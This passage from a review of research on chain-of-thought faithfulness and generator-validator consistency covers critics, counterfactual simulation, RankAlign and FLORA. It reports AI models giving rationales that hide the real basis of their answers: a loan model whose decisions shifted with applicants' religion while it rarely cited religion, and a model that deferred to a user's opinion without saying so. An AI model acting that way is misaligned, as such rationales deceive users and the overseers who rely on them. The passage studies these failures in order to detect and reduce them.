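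Chen and colleagues give no consistency rate for the model before reinforcement learning, so the 57.9% doesn't show that outcome reward lowered consistency. *Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives rates for both before and after. Outcome reward lowered consistency from 85.2% to 81.3% on a test of visual mathematics and from 82.3% to 79.7% on questions about videos. Human experts who read 50 responses from each test also found a fall, but of only three responses on one test and two on the other.

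Agreement between rationale and answer fell more in *Prioritizing the Best* (Jia, Zhang and Jiang, 2026). Between steps 60 and 140 of a training run, the share of responses whose rationale and answer disagreed rose from 6% to 19%. Accuracy rose from 51% to 54% over the whole run. In one example, the model derived −11 in its rationale but answered 10, which happened to be correct.

Outcome reward doesn't always have this effect. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, trained a driving model to follow the paths of expert drivers, and the share of its responses that passed all their consistency checks rose from 27.7% to 43.4%. The model drove poorly at first, with an average error about 50% larger than after training. Its rationales may already have described sensible manoeuvres that it failed to carry out, in which case better driving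 alone would improve the match.

The effect of outcome reward can also depend on how agreement is measured. Huang and colleagues shuffled the answer options, gave the model back its own rationale and checked whether it chose the same answer. On the video questions, outcome reward raised this kind of agreement from 31.4% to 49.8%, although it lowered the judged match on the same test. The likely reason is that many of the earlier rationales ended with a letter, such as "the answer is (C)". A model that follows that sentence exactly will choose the wrong option once (C) stands for something else. Adding a bonus for answers that stayed the same and were correct raised agreement under shuffling to 74.6% and the judged match to 82.8%.

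Jia and colleagues had a language model rank the correct responses to each question by the quality of their reasoning. Correct answers with a contradictory rationale made up 1.2% of all responses, compared with 6.2% under outcome reward alone. The ranking model could not see the images, so it could reward a rationale that read well but misdescribed the image.

### A critic for each step

Foutter and colleagues check the whole route from what the model sees to what it does. Their planner is a *vision-language-action model*, which takes camera images and instructions and outputs movements. It first describes the scene (z₁), then justifies a manoeuvre (z₂), names the manoeuvre (z₃) and finally outputs a path (a). With o for the camera images, they check five pairs:

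- the images and the description, (o, z₁);
- the description and the justification, (z₁, z₂);
- the justification and the named manoeuvre, (z₂, z₃);
- the named manoeuvre and the path, (z₃, a);
- the justification and the path, (z₂, a).

The last pair is there because a path can fit the label "turn right" while ignoring the reason for turning, such as a cyclist who needs room. If R(u, v) is 1 when a pair agrees and 0 when it doesn't, the consistency of a whole response τ is

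$$\mathcal{F}(\tau)=\prod_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{C}}R(u,v)$$

where 𝒞 is the set of five pairs. A single disagreement makes the product 0.

The researchers wanted the planner to drive as well as possible while keeping disagreements rare:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\left[-\mathrm{ADE}(a,a^\star)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\left[R(u,v)\right]\ge 1-\epsilon_{u,v}\ \text{ for every pair}$$

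ADE is the average distance between the planner's path and the expert's path a\*, and ε sets how much disagreement to tolerate. The true R is unavailable during training, so a critic estimates the probability c(u, v) that a pair agrees. To build the critic, the researchers had Gemini 3.1 Pro label examples of driving and reasoning, some with deliberate errors, and fine-tuned a smaller model on the labels. Gemini agreed with the majority of four human annotators on 87 to 95% of examples, depending on the pair. The critic's balanced accuracy on held-out labels was 87%.

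In practice they replaced the constraints with a weighted sum:

$$\max_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\Big[-\mathrm{ADE}(a,a^\star)+\sum_{(u,v)\in\mathcal{C}}\lambda_{u,v}\log c(u,v)\Big]$$

Before weighting, the planner's penalty is about 0.1 for a pair that the critic gives a 90% chance of agreeing, and about 2.3 for a pair given a 10% chance. The weights λ stayed fixed throughout training, so the planner could still exceed the original limits on disagreement.

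The table shows how the planner performed on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany after training on scenes from the United States. In the third row, a judge compares the planner's reasoning with an expert's.

| Training | Path error (ADE) | All five pairs agree | Description fits images | Path fits justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 6.12 | 27.7% | 48.0% | 43.2% |
| Reward for the path | 4.17 | 43.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
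| Judge using expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5% | 76.9% | 64.8% |
| Critic for each pair | 4.32 | 61.4% | 69.2% | 71.1% |

The critic gave the best overall consistency, with a small loss in driving accuracy. But Gemini supplied both the critic's training labels and the final consistency scores, so the planner may have partly learned to produce outputs that Gemini wrongly judges consistent.

The researchers also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. The critic-trained planner recognised the hazard and responded to it for the stated reason in five scenes (7.6%), compared with three for the best competing model. The researchers report this as 1.6 times the competing model's rate.

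Proposition 1 of the paper says that a faithful planner always passes every check, assuming the checks never make mistakes. A planner is faithful if the images influence its path only through its rationale, so changing "keep lane" to "turn right" in the rationale would make it turn right. But a planner could also pass every check by choosing its path directly from the images and writing a rationale that fits. Passing all the checks therefore doesn't establish faithfulness, though failing one is evidence against it.

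Even the first half relies on the proof's assumption that a step the planner derives from the previous one also makes sense given the previous one. A planner could write "the road is clear, so I should brake", and brake because it wrote that. Its rationale would be the real cause of its action, but a competent critic would still mark it as inconsistent. So the checks test for both good reasoning and faithful reasoning, and a failure doesn't show which is missing.

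### Predicting answers to altered questions

A rationale that gives the real reason for an answer should help a reader predict what the model would do without that reason. Hase and Potts (2026) reward rationales that make such predictions possible in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. In their main experiments, they add a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer, to a two-option question. The model writes a rationale and an answer. A second model, the *simulator*, reads both and predicts how the first model would answer without the cue. The rationale counts as faithful if the prediction is correct.

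The reward trains the model to say that the cue changed its answer if, and only if, it did. It doesn't discourage the model from following the professor. In one example, a user says she ate her husband's last doughnut and thinks this was acceptable. Before training, the model agreed with her and gave no sign that her opinion had mattered. After training, it first argued that eating the doughnut was wrong, then wrote that it would adjust its response to align with her perspective, and gave the same answer as before.

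When a rationale fails the test, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it to mention the cue, with up to ten attempts to satisfy the simulator. Training then makes the successful version (r⁺, with answer y⁺) more probable and the failed one (r⁻, with answer y⁻) less probable. Apart from a small constant that keeps the second logarithm finite, the loss is

$$-w\log p_\theta(r^+,y^+\mid x)\;-\;0.4\,w\log\big(1-p_\theta(r^-,y^-\mid x)\big)$$

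The weight w is higher for rationales that change whether the simulator predicts correctly, compared with a simulator that sees only the answer.

Training gpt-oss-120b with rewritten rationales helped the simulator detect when a cue had changed the model's answer. On a test of logical entailment, the simulator detected 12% of the changed answers before training and 87% after, with a false-alarm rate below 3%. Hase and Potts also tested six kinds of cue that they had left out of training. On a scale that combines detections and false alarms, where 100% is perfect, training with rewritten rationales reached 81% on these cues, compared with about 67% for reinforcement learning without rewriting. The improvement also carried over to other datasets, including medical exam questions.

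The improvement did not carry over to cues *against* an option, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. For Qwen3-235B, the combined score on these cues rose only from 53% to 57%, even though the training included them. The score on cues in favour of an option rose from 34% to 72%.

More general alterations, such as asking about a different substance or swapping "most" for "least", produced gains of about 2 percentage points. On two of the four datasets, a simulator that never saw the rationale also improved, so the model's answers had become easier to predict and the rationales accounted for little of the gain. A further experiment suggests that this setting is harder because a rationale can't mention every fact that might have changed the answer. Hase and Potts put the cue in the altered question instead of the original, so the model had to guess in advance which cue to discuss, and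 it often discussed the wrong one.

The reward can also change what the model does. A rationale helps the simulator most when a cue has changed the model's answer, so weighting these cases heavily teaches the model both to follow cues and to admit it. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 because it kept the rate at which large models followed cues roughly constant. Higher weights could make the model follow cues more often, which is the wrong way to make its actions match its admissions.

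### Matching the words behind a decision and its explanation

In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2026) study explanations that a model writes after choosing an answer. They compare the words of the question that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation. This requires neither a judge of the reasoning nor a list of alterations.

Their main tool is LIME, a method that hides random sets of words, records how the probability of an output changes, and estimates from this how much each word contributed. They apply it once to the answer and once to the explanation, then rank the words by importance in each case. The match is the Spearman correlation between the two rankings:

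$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{m}d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where m is the number of words and d<sub>i</sub> is the difference between the two ranks of word i. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

For each question, the model writes five explanations. The one with the highest correlation becomes the preferred output in DPO, and the one with the lowest becomes the rejected output. Training on these pairs raised Llama-3.1-8B's average correlation on a test of common-sense questions from 0.182 to 0.206 and changed accuracy by less than one percentage point. Supervised fine-tuning on only the best explanations lowered the correlation to 0.107, so the model needed the contrast with bad examples.

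The gains are real but small, and for the smaller Llama-3.2-3B they depended on changes to the model's decisions as well as its explanations. When Admoni and colleagues paired the trained model's explanations with the original model's answers, the correlation rose only from 0.225 to 0.227. When the trained model produced both, it reached 0.247.

More seriously, the result depends on how one measures influence. Admoni and colleagues repeated the work with a gradient-based method, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each word's internal representation. Training on one method's scores largely failed to improve the other's. The two methods chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would, on average, produce the same figures, though Admoni and colleagues call the agreement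 moderate. It is hard to say that training made explanations reflect the basis of a decision when two standard ways of finding that basis disagree this much.

### One loan decision under three checks

Suppose a model approves a loan for a citizen who earns £30,000 and refuses one to a foreign national with the same income and debts. Its rationale for the refusal is that £30,000 is too little to support the loan.

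Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, found a similar case with religion instead of nationality. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, pairs of loan applications that differed in a sentence about the applicant's religion. In one pair, the model rejected one application and approved the other. Its rationales described the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the first case and as outweighed by good credit in the second. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When the decision changed, the responses cited religion as a reason only 12.4% of the time.

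The step-by-step critic would accept the £30,000 rationale because the income is correct, a low income is a reason to refuse, and the model did refuse. The critic evaluates one application at a time, so its input doesn't show that the citizen got the loan. The bonus in *GRPO-CARE* has another weakness. The second model receives the application as well as the rationale, so if it is also biased against foreigners, it will assign a high probability to refusal regardless of the rationale.

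Simulation can catch the problem. The simulator reads that the income is too low and predicts that a citizen with the same income would also be refused, but the model approves the citizen. This mismatch appears only if someone thought to change the nationality. If the alterations change only the income, the simulator may predict every answer correctly from the rationale.

A rationalisation could pass even a test that changes the applicant's nationality by citing a proxy. If the model cites a "short credit history in this country", the simulator may predict that a citizen would be approved, even though the model never mentioned nationality. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that their own test for unstated reasons can miss such proxies. The model could also make its stated reason fit both decisions by refusing the citizen too, which would harm the citizen.

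The comparison of influential words doesn't require anyone to suspect nationality in advance. If the nationality drives the refusal and the income drives the explanation, the two rankings should differ. However, a rank correlation gives one decisive word little weight. Take an application of 100 words in which nationality ranks first for the decision and last for the explanation, while the other 99 words keep their order. Each of those words moves by one place, so

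$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\,(99^2+99)}{100\,(100^2-1)}\approx 0.94$$

The explanation would score almost perfectly despite leaving out the fact that decided the case.

It could do better still if nationality influenced the explanation without being mentioned in it. In the two accounts of the same debt ratio, the sentence about religion apparently changed how the model described the applicant's finances, so it influenced the wording of the rationale as well as the decision. A method that compares influences would count this as agreement, even though the rationale discusses only debt.

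One might hope to expose such rationales by testing whether the model needs them at all. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a rationale short after each of its T tokens and measure how the probability of the model's final answer changes. Their score is

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(p_k\,\|\,p_T\big)$$

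where p<sub>k</sub> is the probability of the answer after the first k tokens and JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far it is from the probability after the full rationale. A score near 0 means that the model had effectively settled on its answer before it began to reason. After Qwen2.5-3B trained on outcome reward, the score had fallen on 19 of 40 tasks, and it ended below 0.1 on 18. Adding the score to the reward, along with a measure of how clearly the rationale points to an answer, raised it without a loss of accuracy.

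This would expose a loan model that decides to refuse first and writes about income afterwards. But suppose that nationality leads the model to call the same £30,000 "inadequate" for one applicant and "steady" for the other, and the model then decides according to that word. Cutting the rationale short would change the probability of refusal, and replacing "inadequate" with "steady" would change the decision. The model would even meet the strict definition of faithfulness behind Proposition 1, because nationality affects the decision only through the rationale. Yet the rationale would not show that the model treated the two applicants differently, and finding this out would require changing the nationality and comparing the results.

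## Making a model accept the answers it gives: generator-validator consistency

A simpler test than checking a rationale is to have a model answer a question as generator and then ask it, as validator, whether the answer is correct. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "what is 7+8" with 15, but when asked whether 7+8=15 was true or false, it answered "False". Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, used this example to introduce a measure of the mismatch and a training method that later work has built on.

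### Keeping the pairs that agree

Li and colleagues randomise which validator response counts as consistent, so a validator that always gives the same response scores about 50%. If they only measured how often a model accepts its own answers, a model that calls everything correct would score 100%. On three of their six tasks, including arithmetic, they randomly ask the generator for either a correct answer or a deliberately wrong one. The generator and validator count as consistent if the validator accepts an answer that was meant to be correct or rejects one that was meant to be wrong. On the other three tasks, the validator chooses between two texts in random order, such as a plain sentence and the model's attempt at a funnier version.

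By this measure, GPT-3.5 was consistent 79.1% of the time in June 2023 and GPT-4 75.8%. The figure for Alpaca-30B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, was 59.9%.

The training method, *consistency fine-tuning*, is a loop:

1. The model answers a set of questions as generator.
2. The same model judges those answers as validator.
3. The researchers discard every pair in which the two disagree.
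4. They fine-tune the original model on both halves of the remaining pairs.
5. The fine-tuned model produces the answers and judgements for the next round.

Step 4 is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the pairs that survived. It raises the probability of each answer given its question, and of each judgement given the answer under review. Nobody has to supply a correct answer. Either side can move towards the other, since the model learns to give answers that it would accept and to accept answers that it would give. (Training towards the majority among several answers to one question also needs no labels, but it involves no judge.)

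Alpaca-30B's average consistency started at 65.1%, higher than the earlier 59.9% because the researchers now let the model write out its working on the two arithmetic tasks. It rose to 85.9% after one round, 93.0% after two and 94.1% after three. As a control, they fine-tuned the model on all of its pairs, including the inconsistent ones, and consistency was 63.4%. The gain therefore came from filtering out inconsistent pairs, not from extra practice on the tasks.

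Much of the gain in consistency carried over to held-out tests. After a model was trained on questions from one trivia collection, its consistency on another rose from 71.4% to 86.1%. Consistency also rose from 65.9% to 87.1% on writing styles not used in training, and from 75.3% to 89.9% on new categories of harmful question.

### Agreement without accuracy

Filtering for agreement can also make a model more accurate. If the generator is right 60% of the time and the validator correctly judges 75% of right answers and 75% of wrong ones, then 0.45/(0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%, of the answers the validator accepts are correct. Filtering had a similar effect in arithmetic, where it raised the share of Alpaca-30B's answers that were correct from 66% to 83%. One round of training on the filtered pairs then raised the generator's accuracy from 66.8% to 71.5% and the validator's from 74.3% to 86.9%.

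The calculation depends on the generator and validator making different mistakes. If they make the same ones, agreement is no longer a sign of correctness, and the pairs that are kept always include some in which both are wrong. Training on those pairs teaches the model to make the mistake and to judge it correct.

This appears to have happened on a puzzle task that Li and colleagues call plan arithmetic. The model sees an equation such as 4×19 + 3×11 = 109 and has to change one number on the left so that the result is 52. The fourth column of the table below gives the consistency expected from generator accuracy g and validator accuracy v, if half the requests are for wrong answers and the model can always produce a wrong answer on request. The formula is ½[gv + (1 − g)(1 − v)] + ½v.

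| Round of training | Generator accuracy | Validator accuracy | Expected consistency | Reported consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 97.0% | 71% | 71.2% |
| 1 | 63.1% | 96.5% | 79% | 82.4% |
| 2 | 62.5% | 95.2% | 78% | 96.9% |
| 3 | 47.5% | 96.3% | 72% | 97.0% |

Before training, the expected and reported figures match. By the third round they are 25 points apart, and the generator has lost nearly all of its first-round gain. To reach 97% overall, the validator must have accepted at least 94% of the answers the model gave when asked for a correct one, although fewer than half of these were correct. If all the figures come from similar problems, the validator accepted nearly nine in ten of the wrong answers in this group. Its measured accuracy stayed high because the researchers tested it on wrong answers from a different model, text-davinci-003.

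The randomisation doesn't prevent this. It rewards the validator for working out which request the generator received, and a failed attempt at a right answer may look quite different from a deliberate error. On a task where the validator has to tell which of two personas wrote a text, GPT-3.5 scored 79.6% and GPT-4 only 52.0%. In the conference version of the paper, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) attribute the difference to GPT-3.5's tendency to refuse with a sentence that named its persona, which makes the agreement trivial because the text itself contains the validator's answer.

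The conference version also reports two weaker results. In Alpaca-7B, a smaller model, training on trivia raised consistency from 68.5% to 75.6% and the validator's accuracy from 59.8% to 75.3%, but the generator's score fell from 62.6% to 50.4%. For Alpaca-30B, the high trivia scores depended on letting the validator choose between a right and a wrong answer. When it saw one answer and had to call it true or false, as in the 7+8 example, training raised consistency only from 51.3% to 54.5%, barely above chance. Li and colleagues describe the trends in the two formats as similar, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers.

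One way to avoid shared mistakes is to reward the model's judgements for being correct instead of for agreeing with its answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) does this by comparing the model's verdict on each of its own solutions with a label derived from a reference solution. The model then gets no reward for approving its own errors, but the method needs questions with known answers.

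Newer models show the same separation between agreement and accuracy without any consistency training. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on twelve tasks in which a model produces something on request and then judges whether the result meets that request. In one task, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then tries to solve it. In another, Gemini 2.5 listed the attributes of a soccer pitch's six-yard line, then denied that the line had all of them.

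They compared these scores with how often each model repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models also made more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for their scores on medical exam questions (p = 0.036). Within a single model, though, consistency on a medical concept did not predict mistakes about it (p = 0.66). With only ten models, any other trait that varies between them could produce the link. One candidate is a tendency to say yes, which Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge they have not separated from consistency. A model that approves whatever it sees would do well on many of their tests and would also approve incomplete medical advice.

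### Ranking all the candidate answers

A model that accepts its own answer still contradicts itself if it also accepts a conflicting one. To produce this contradiction, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for an invented disease, and later on a new version of each fact with a different answer. The models switched to giving the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one.

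The same experiments showed that models learn to recognise a fact before they can produce it, and keep the ability to recognise it for longer when training moves on to other material. GPT 5.4 shows a similar gap on the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score 50% of the time, but accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. So the generator and validator sometimes disagree because the model can't recall an answer it would recognise, not because it holds conflicting opinions.

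Detecting contradictions beyond the model's own answer requires comparing the generator and validator on many candidate answers. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives every question-answer pair two scores and computes the correlation between them. The generator's score is the log-odds that the model would begin its reply with that answer. The validator's score is the log of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no" when the model judges the answer.

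The answers of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, illustrate a low correlation. It answered "yes" when asked whether poodles are mammals but was unlikely to complete "a poodle is a kind of" with "mammal". It answered "no" when asked whether olives are fruit, even though "fruit" was its most likely completion of the same sentence about olives.

RankAlign trains the validator to put answers in the same order as the generator. Take two question-answer pairs, w and l, where the generator gives a clearly higher probability to the answer in w. If q<sub>w</sub> and q<sub>l</sub> are the prompts that ask the validator about them, the loss is

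$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log p_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid q_w)-\log p_\theta(\text{Yes}\mid q_l)\big]\Big)$$

The loss falls as "yes" becomes more likely for w than for l. The formula looks like DPO's, but RankAlign compares one output, "yes", across two prompts instead of two outputs for one prompt, and it has no reference model. The researchers also tried the reverse, training the generator to follow the validator's ranking, but this worked less well. They suggest that the generator's probabilities may be better calibrated than the validator's.

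RankAlign raised the correlation by 0.318 on average. For Gemma-2-2B, the correlation rose from 0.764 to 0.942 on naming categories, from 0.584 to 0.766 on judging synonyms, and from 0.194 to 0.568 on trivia. The improvement on categories persisted when the test set shared no words with the training set.

Transfer between tasks was mixed. Training Gemma on categories raised its correlation on synonyms by 0.134 and on trivia by 0.197, but lowered it on predicting the last word of a passage by 0.109. Training on last-word prediction lowered the correlation on all three other tasks, by up to 0.265. The gains and losses were smaller for Llama-3.2-3B.

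The trivia results reveal a more serious problem. Every answer in that dataset was correct, so a good validator should have accepted them all. The table shows the results for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, including those for a version of consistency fine-tuning that Rodriguez and colleagues adapted for comparison.

| Training | Correlation | Correct answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.193 | 64.3% |
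| Consistency fine-tuning | 0.404 | 100.0% |
| RankAlign | 0.654 | 0.0% |

After RankAlign, the model rejected every correct answer in the test, including those it was itself most likely to give, even though it had the best correlation of the three. The version of Llama-3.2-3B without instruction tuning ended up accepting 5%. The perfect acceptance rate after consistency fine-tuning is not reassuring either, because the test contained no wrong answers, so it can't distinguish a good validator from one that accepts everything.

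The loss helps explain the collapse. It depends only on the difference between two log-probabilities, so it doesn't change if the probability of "yes" falls by the same factor for every answer. Log-probabilities can't rise above zero, so a large difference requires a very low probability of "yes" for at least one of the answers. And since all the trivia answers were correct, training on these pairs pushed the validator to give correct answers lower scores when the generator was less likely to say them.

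### Why a correct answer can be unlikely

"Myocardial infarction" and "heart attack" name the same thing, so a validator should accept either, but a generator will usually say "heart attack". The problem is worse when a question has several correct answers. Asked for an example of a noble gas, a model that knows all seven will probably say helium or neon and almost never oganesson. How rarely it says oganesson reflects how common the word is and how many other answers compete with it, and is only weak evidence of whether the model takes oganesson to be a noble gas.

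Three of the RankAlign researchers and a new co-author proposed a correction for this, called FLORA, in *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026). They first work out how an ideally consistent speaker's answers and judgements would be related, then train real models towards that relation.

The ideal speaker is uncertain about which answers are valid, so its belief is a probability distribution over *sets* of valid answers. Suppose that, for the question "Name a noble gas", it gives probability 0.8 to the set containing helium and xenon, and 0.2 to the set containing only helium. As a validator, it should accept xenon with probability 0.8.

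As a generator, the speaker never gives an answer it takes to be invalid, but it prefers some valid answers to others. Suppose it names xenon 5% of the time when xenon is valid. Its overall probability of saying xenon is then 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, and its probability of saying helium is 0.96. Helium is 24 times as likely, even though the speaker is fairly confident about both.

The correction comes from asking the same speaker for a *wrong* answer. The speaker now avoids valid answers, so it can say xenon only if xenon is not a noble gas. Suppose it picks xenon 10% of the time in that case. The probability of getting xenon as a wrong answer is then 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.02. A word that is rare in general will also be rare as a wrong answer, so dividing 0.04 by 0.02 should remove most of the effect of rarity.

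### Theorem 1

In general, write p(S) for the probability that S is the set of valid answers to a question, π(y | S) for the chance of choosing y when asked for a valid answer, and π′(y | S) for the chance of choosing y when asked for an invalid one. The validator, the generator and the wrong-answer generator give y the probabilities

$$p_V(y)=\sum_{S\ni y}p(S),\qquad p_G(y)=\sum_{S\ni y}p(S)\,\pi(y\mid S),\qquad p_{G'}(y)=\sum_{S\not\ni y}p(S)\,\pi'(y\mid S)$$

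The sums for p<sub>V</sub> and p<sub>G</sub> cover the sets that contain y, and the sum for p<sub>G′</sub> covers those that don't. Dividing p<sub>G</sub> by p<sub>V</sub> gives the average chance of saying y, given that y is valid. Dividing p<sub>G′</sub> by 1 − p<sub>V</sub> gives the average chance of offering y as a wrong answer, given that it is invalid:

$$\frac{p_G(y)}{p_V(y)}=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi(y\mid S)\mid y\in S\big],\qquad \frac{p_{G'}(y)}{1-p_V(y)}=\mathbb{E}\big[\pi'(y\mid S)\mid y\notin S\big]$$

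Call the ratio of these averages r, with the wrong-answer average on top. Dividing one equation by the other and rearranging gives the theorem:

$$\frac{p_V(y)}{1-p_V(y)}=\frac{p_G(y)}{p_{G'}(y)}\cdot r(y),\qquad r(y)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\pi'(y\mid S)\mid y\notin S]}{\mathbb{E}[\pi(y\mid S)\mid y\in S]}$$

For xenon, the validator's odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4. The ratio of the two generators is 0.04/0.02 = 2, and r is 0.10/0.05 = 2, so the two sides match. The theorem requires p<sub>V</sub> to lie strictly between 0 and 1, so it doesn't cover helium, which is valid in both sets and has infinite odds.

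No one can observe r in a real model, so Rodriguez and colleagues assume that it is close to 1 and drop it. Their corrected score is

$$s(y)=\log p_G(y)-\log p_{G'}(y)$$

For xenon, the score is log 2 (about 0.69), while the validator's log-odds are log 4 (about 1.39). The score understates the speaker's confidence because this speaker offers xenon more readily as a wrong answer than as a right one.

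The theorem only rearranges definitions, and for any three probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, some value of r makes the equation true. It can therefore show that a model is inconsistent only if there are independent reasons to restrict r. Training requires a weaker assumption than the researchers make, because FLORA compares answers to the same question. If r were 2 for all of them, every score would be too low by the same amount and the order would still be right. If r varies between answers, the order can be wrong. For example, an answer that the validator accepts with probability 0.7 has odds of about 2.3. If its r is 0.5, the ratio of its generator probabilities is about 4.7, and it ranks above xenon even though it is less credible.

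The ideal speaker also obeys a rule that doesn't involve r. It can't say y more often than it believes y to be valid, so p<sub>G</sub> never exceeds p<sub>V</sub>. A model that generates "fruit" half the time but accepts it only a fifth of the time breaks this rule, however common the word is.

### Training with the corrected score

FLORA reverses RankAlign's direction and trains the generator to follow the validator. The researchers chose tasks on which the validator was better than the generator. In one task, the prompt asks for an email with at least ten placeholders in square brackets. Before this training, the model gives a high probability to a short email with too few placeholders but rejects the same email when asked to judge it.

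For two answers to the same question, call y⁺ the one that the validator rates clearly higher and y⁻ the other. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(s(y^+\mid x)-s(y^-\mid x)\big)+\lambda_G\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{answers}}+\lambda_V\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{judgements}}$$

The first term pushes the corrected scores into the validator's order. The other two, weighted by λ<sub>G</sub> and λ<sub>V</sub>, are ordinary supervised fine-tuning on answers with known labels. They make the model more likely to produce correct answers and to judge labelled answers correctly. The researchers also drop any pair in which the validator's preference contradicts a label. Unlike consistency fine-tuning, FLORA therefore trains for correctness as well as agreement, and the labels give it some protection against the validator's mistakes.

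The method has two versions. One asks the model for wrong answers, as in the theory. The other replaces p<sub>G′</sub> with the probability of the text with no question before it, which takes less compute and also penalises common phrases.

For each method, the table shows *discrimination*, then the correlation with the validator. Discrimination is the chance that a correct response gets a higher corrected score than an incorrect one; random scores would give 50%. For each test, the FLORA column uses the version with better discrimination, which gives FLORA a slight advantage.

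| Task and model | Untrained | Supervised fine-tuning | RankAlign | FLORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, Gemma-2-9B | 78.2%, 0.355 | 74.4%, 0.295 | 74.9%, 0.299 | 85.1%, 0.628 |
| Instructions, Qwen3.5-9B | 69.3%, 0.215 | 73.1%, 0.241 | 75.4%, 0.328 | 79.6%, 0.433 |
| Coding, Gemma-4-31B | 72.9%, 0.224 | 84.5%, 0.285 | 86.9%, 0.409 | 94.2%, 0.763 |
| Coding, Qwen3.5-9B | 65.7%, 0.304 | 94.1%, 0.563 | 90.2%, 0.695 | 88.9%, 0.685 |
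| Categories, Gemma-2-9B | 81.2%, 0.480 | 88.1%, 0.640 | 91.6%, 0.752 | 92.5%, 0.738 |
| Categories, Qwen3.5-9B | 73.5%, 0.429 | 82.6%, 0.486 | 88.2%, 0.704 | 88.2%, 0.694 |

FLORA clearly did best on coding with the larger Gemma model and on following instructions, though the instruction tests used only 20 prompts. It roughly tied with RankAlign on categories, and on coding with Qwen it discriminated less well than plain supervised fine-tuning. The version used also matters, since asking Gemma-2-9B for wrong answers on the instruction task gave 60.8%, well below the untrained model.

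Using the corrected score removes some of the apparent gap before any training. On categories, Gemma-2-9B's raw probabilities separated correct from incorrect answers 66.9% of the time, compared with 81.2% for the corrected score. Training then raised this to 92.5%. But the correction doesn't always help. For Gemma-4-31B on coding, the version of the correction without a question lowered the correlation from 0.341 to 0.224, and the untrained entry in the table uses that version. The gain from training is still large when measured against the best untrained score, 0.385, but smaller than it appears in the table.

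Validator accuracy on coding with Gemma-4-31B rose from 71.4% to 88.3%. The largest drop was about three percentage points, on categories, so the validators did not collapse as they had under RankAlign.

All these tests score fixed sets of responses, many of them written by other models. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that these tests don't show any effect on the answer a model gives when it picks its most likely words. It is still unknown whether FLORA changed the model's actions or only the probabilities behind them.

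### Judging an answer and acting on it

So far the model's answer has counted as the action and its judgement of that answer as the statement. But the answer "xenon" is also a claim about the world, so a model that then accepts it has made the same claim twice. Someone who says the ice is safe and repeats it when asked gives listeners little new information, much less than they would give by stepping onto the ice.

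A model might also agree with itself without having one belief behind both responses. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compared models' judgements of whether sentences are grammatical with the probabilities they assign to those sentences. It found no sign that a model's judgements drew on its own probabilities in particular. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) considers the possibility that, if this is right, models judge sentences using factual knowledge, like knowledge of a recipe or a chess opening, that is separate from the knowledge they use to write them. Failure to find a connection is weaker than evidence that none exists. But if the two kinds of knowledge are separate, consistency training may only copy one into the other.

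A consistency test is harder to pass by repetition if it involves a choice with stakes. The answer "yes, xenon is a noble gas" fits any degree of belief above one half, but a bet can narrow the range. If a speaker pays 70p for a ticket worth £1 if xenon is a noble gas, and refuses to pay 90p, its degree of belief lies between 0.7 and 0.9. The highest price it will pay has to fit the probability it reports, and a speaker that tended to agree to everything would overpay.

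A model's choices can also reveal information that its statements leave out. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) elicits a probability and a decision from models about the same unknown, then tests whether the decision helps predict the truth once the stated probability is known. For a rational agent that reports its full belief, the decision shouldn't help. But if a model reports 0.8 for a hundred claims and bets mostly on the true ones, its bets reflect information missing from its stated probabilities.

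Smolin and Wilder used a model's choices to work out the probability at which it switched from one option to the other, and compared this with the probability at which it should have switched, given the stakes in the prompt. Based on the probabilities they had reported, weaker models often switched at the wrong point, while more capable models came significantly closer to the right one. The stakes existed only in the prompt, so the models faced no real danger. But the task still requires a model to combine what it says with what it stands to gain or lose, which consistency fine-tuning, RankAlign and FLORA do not.

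## Training a model to agree with itself across answers

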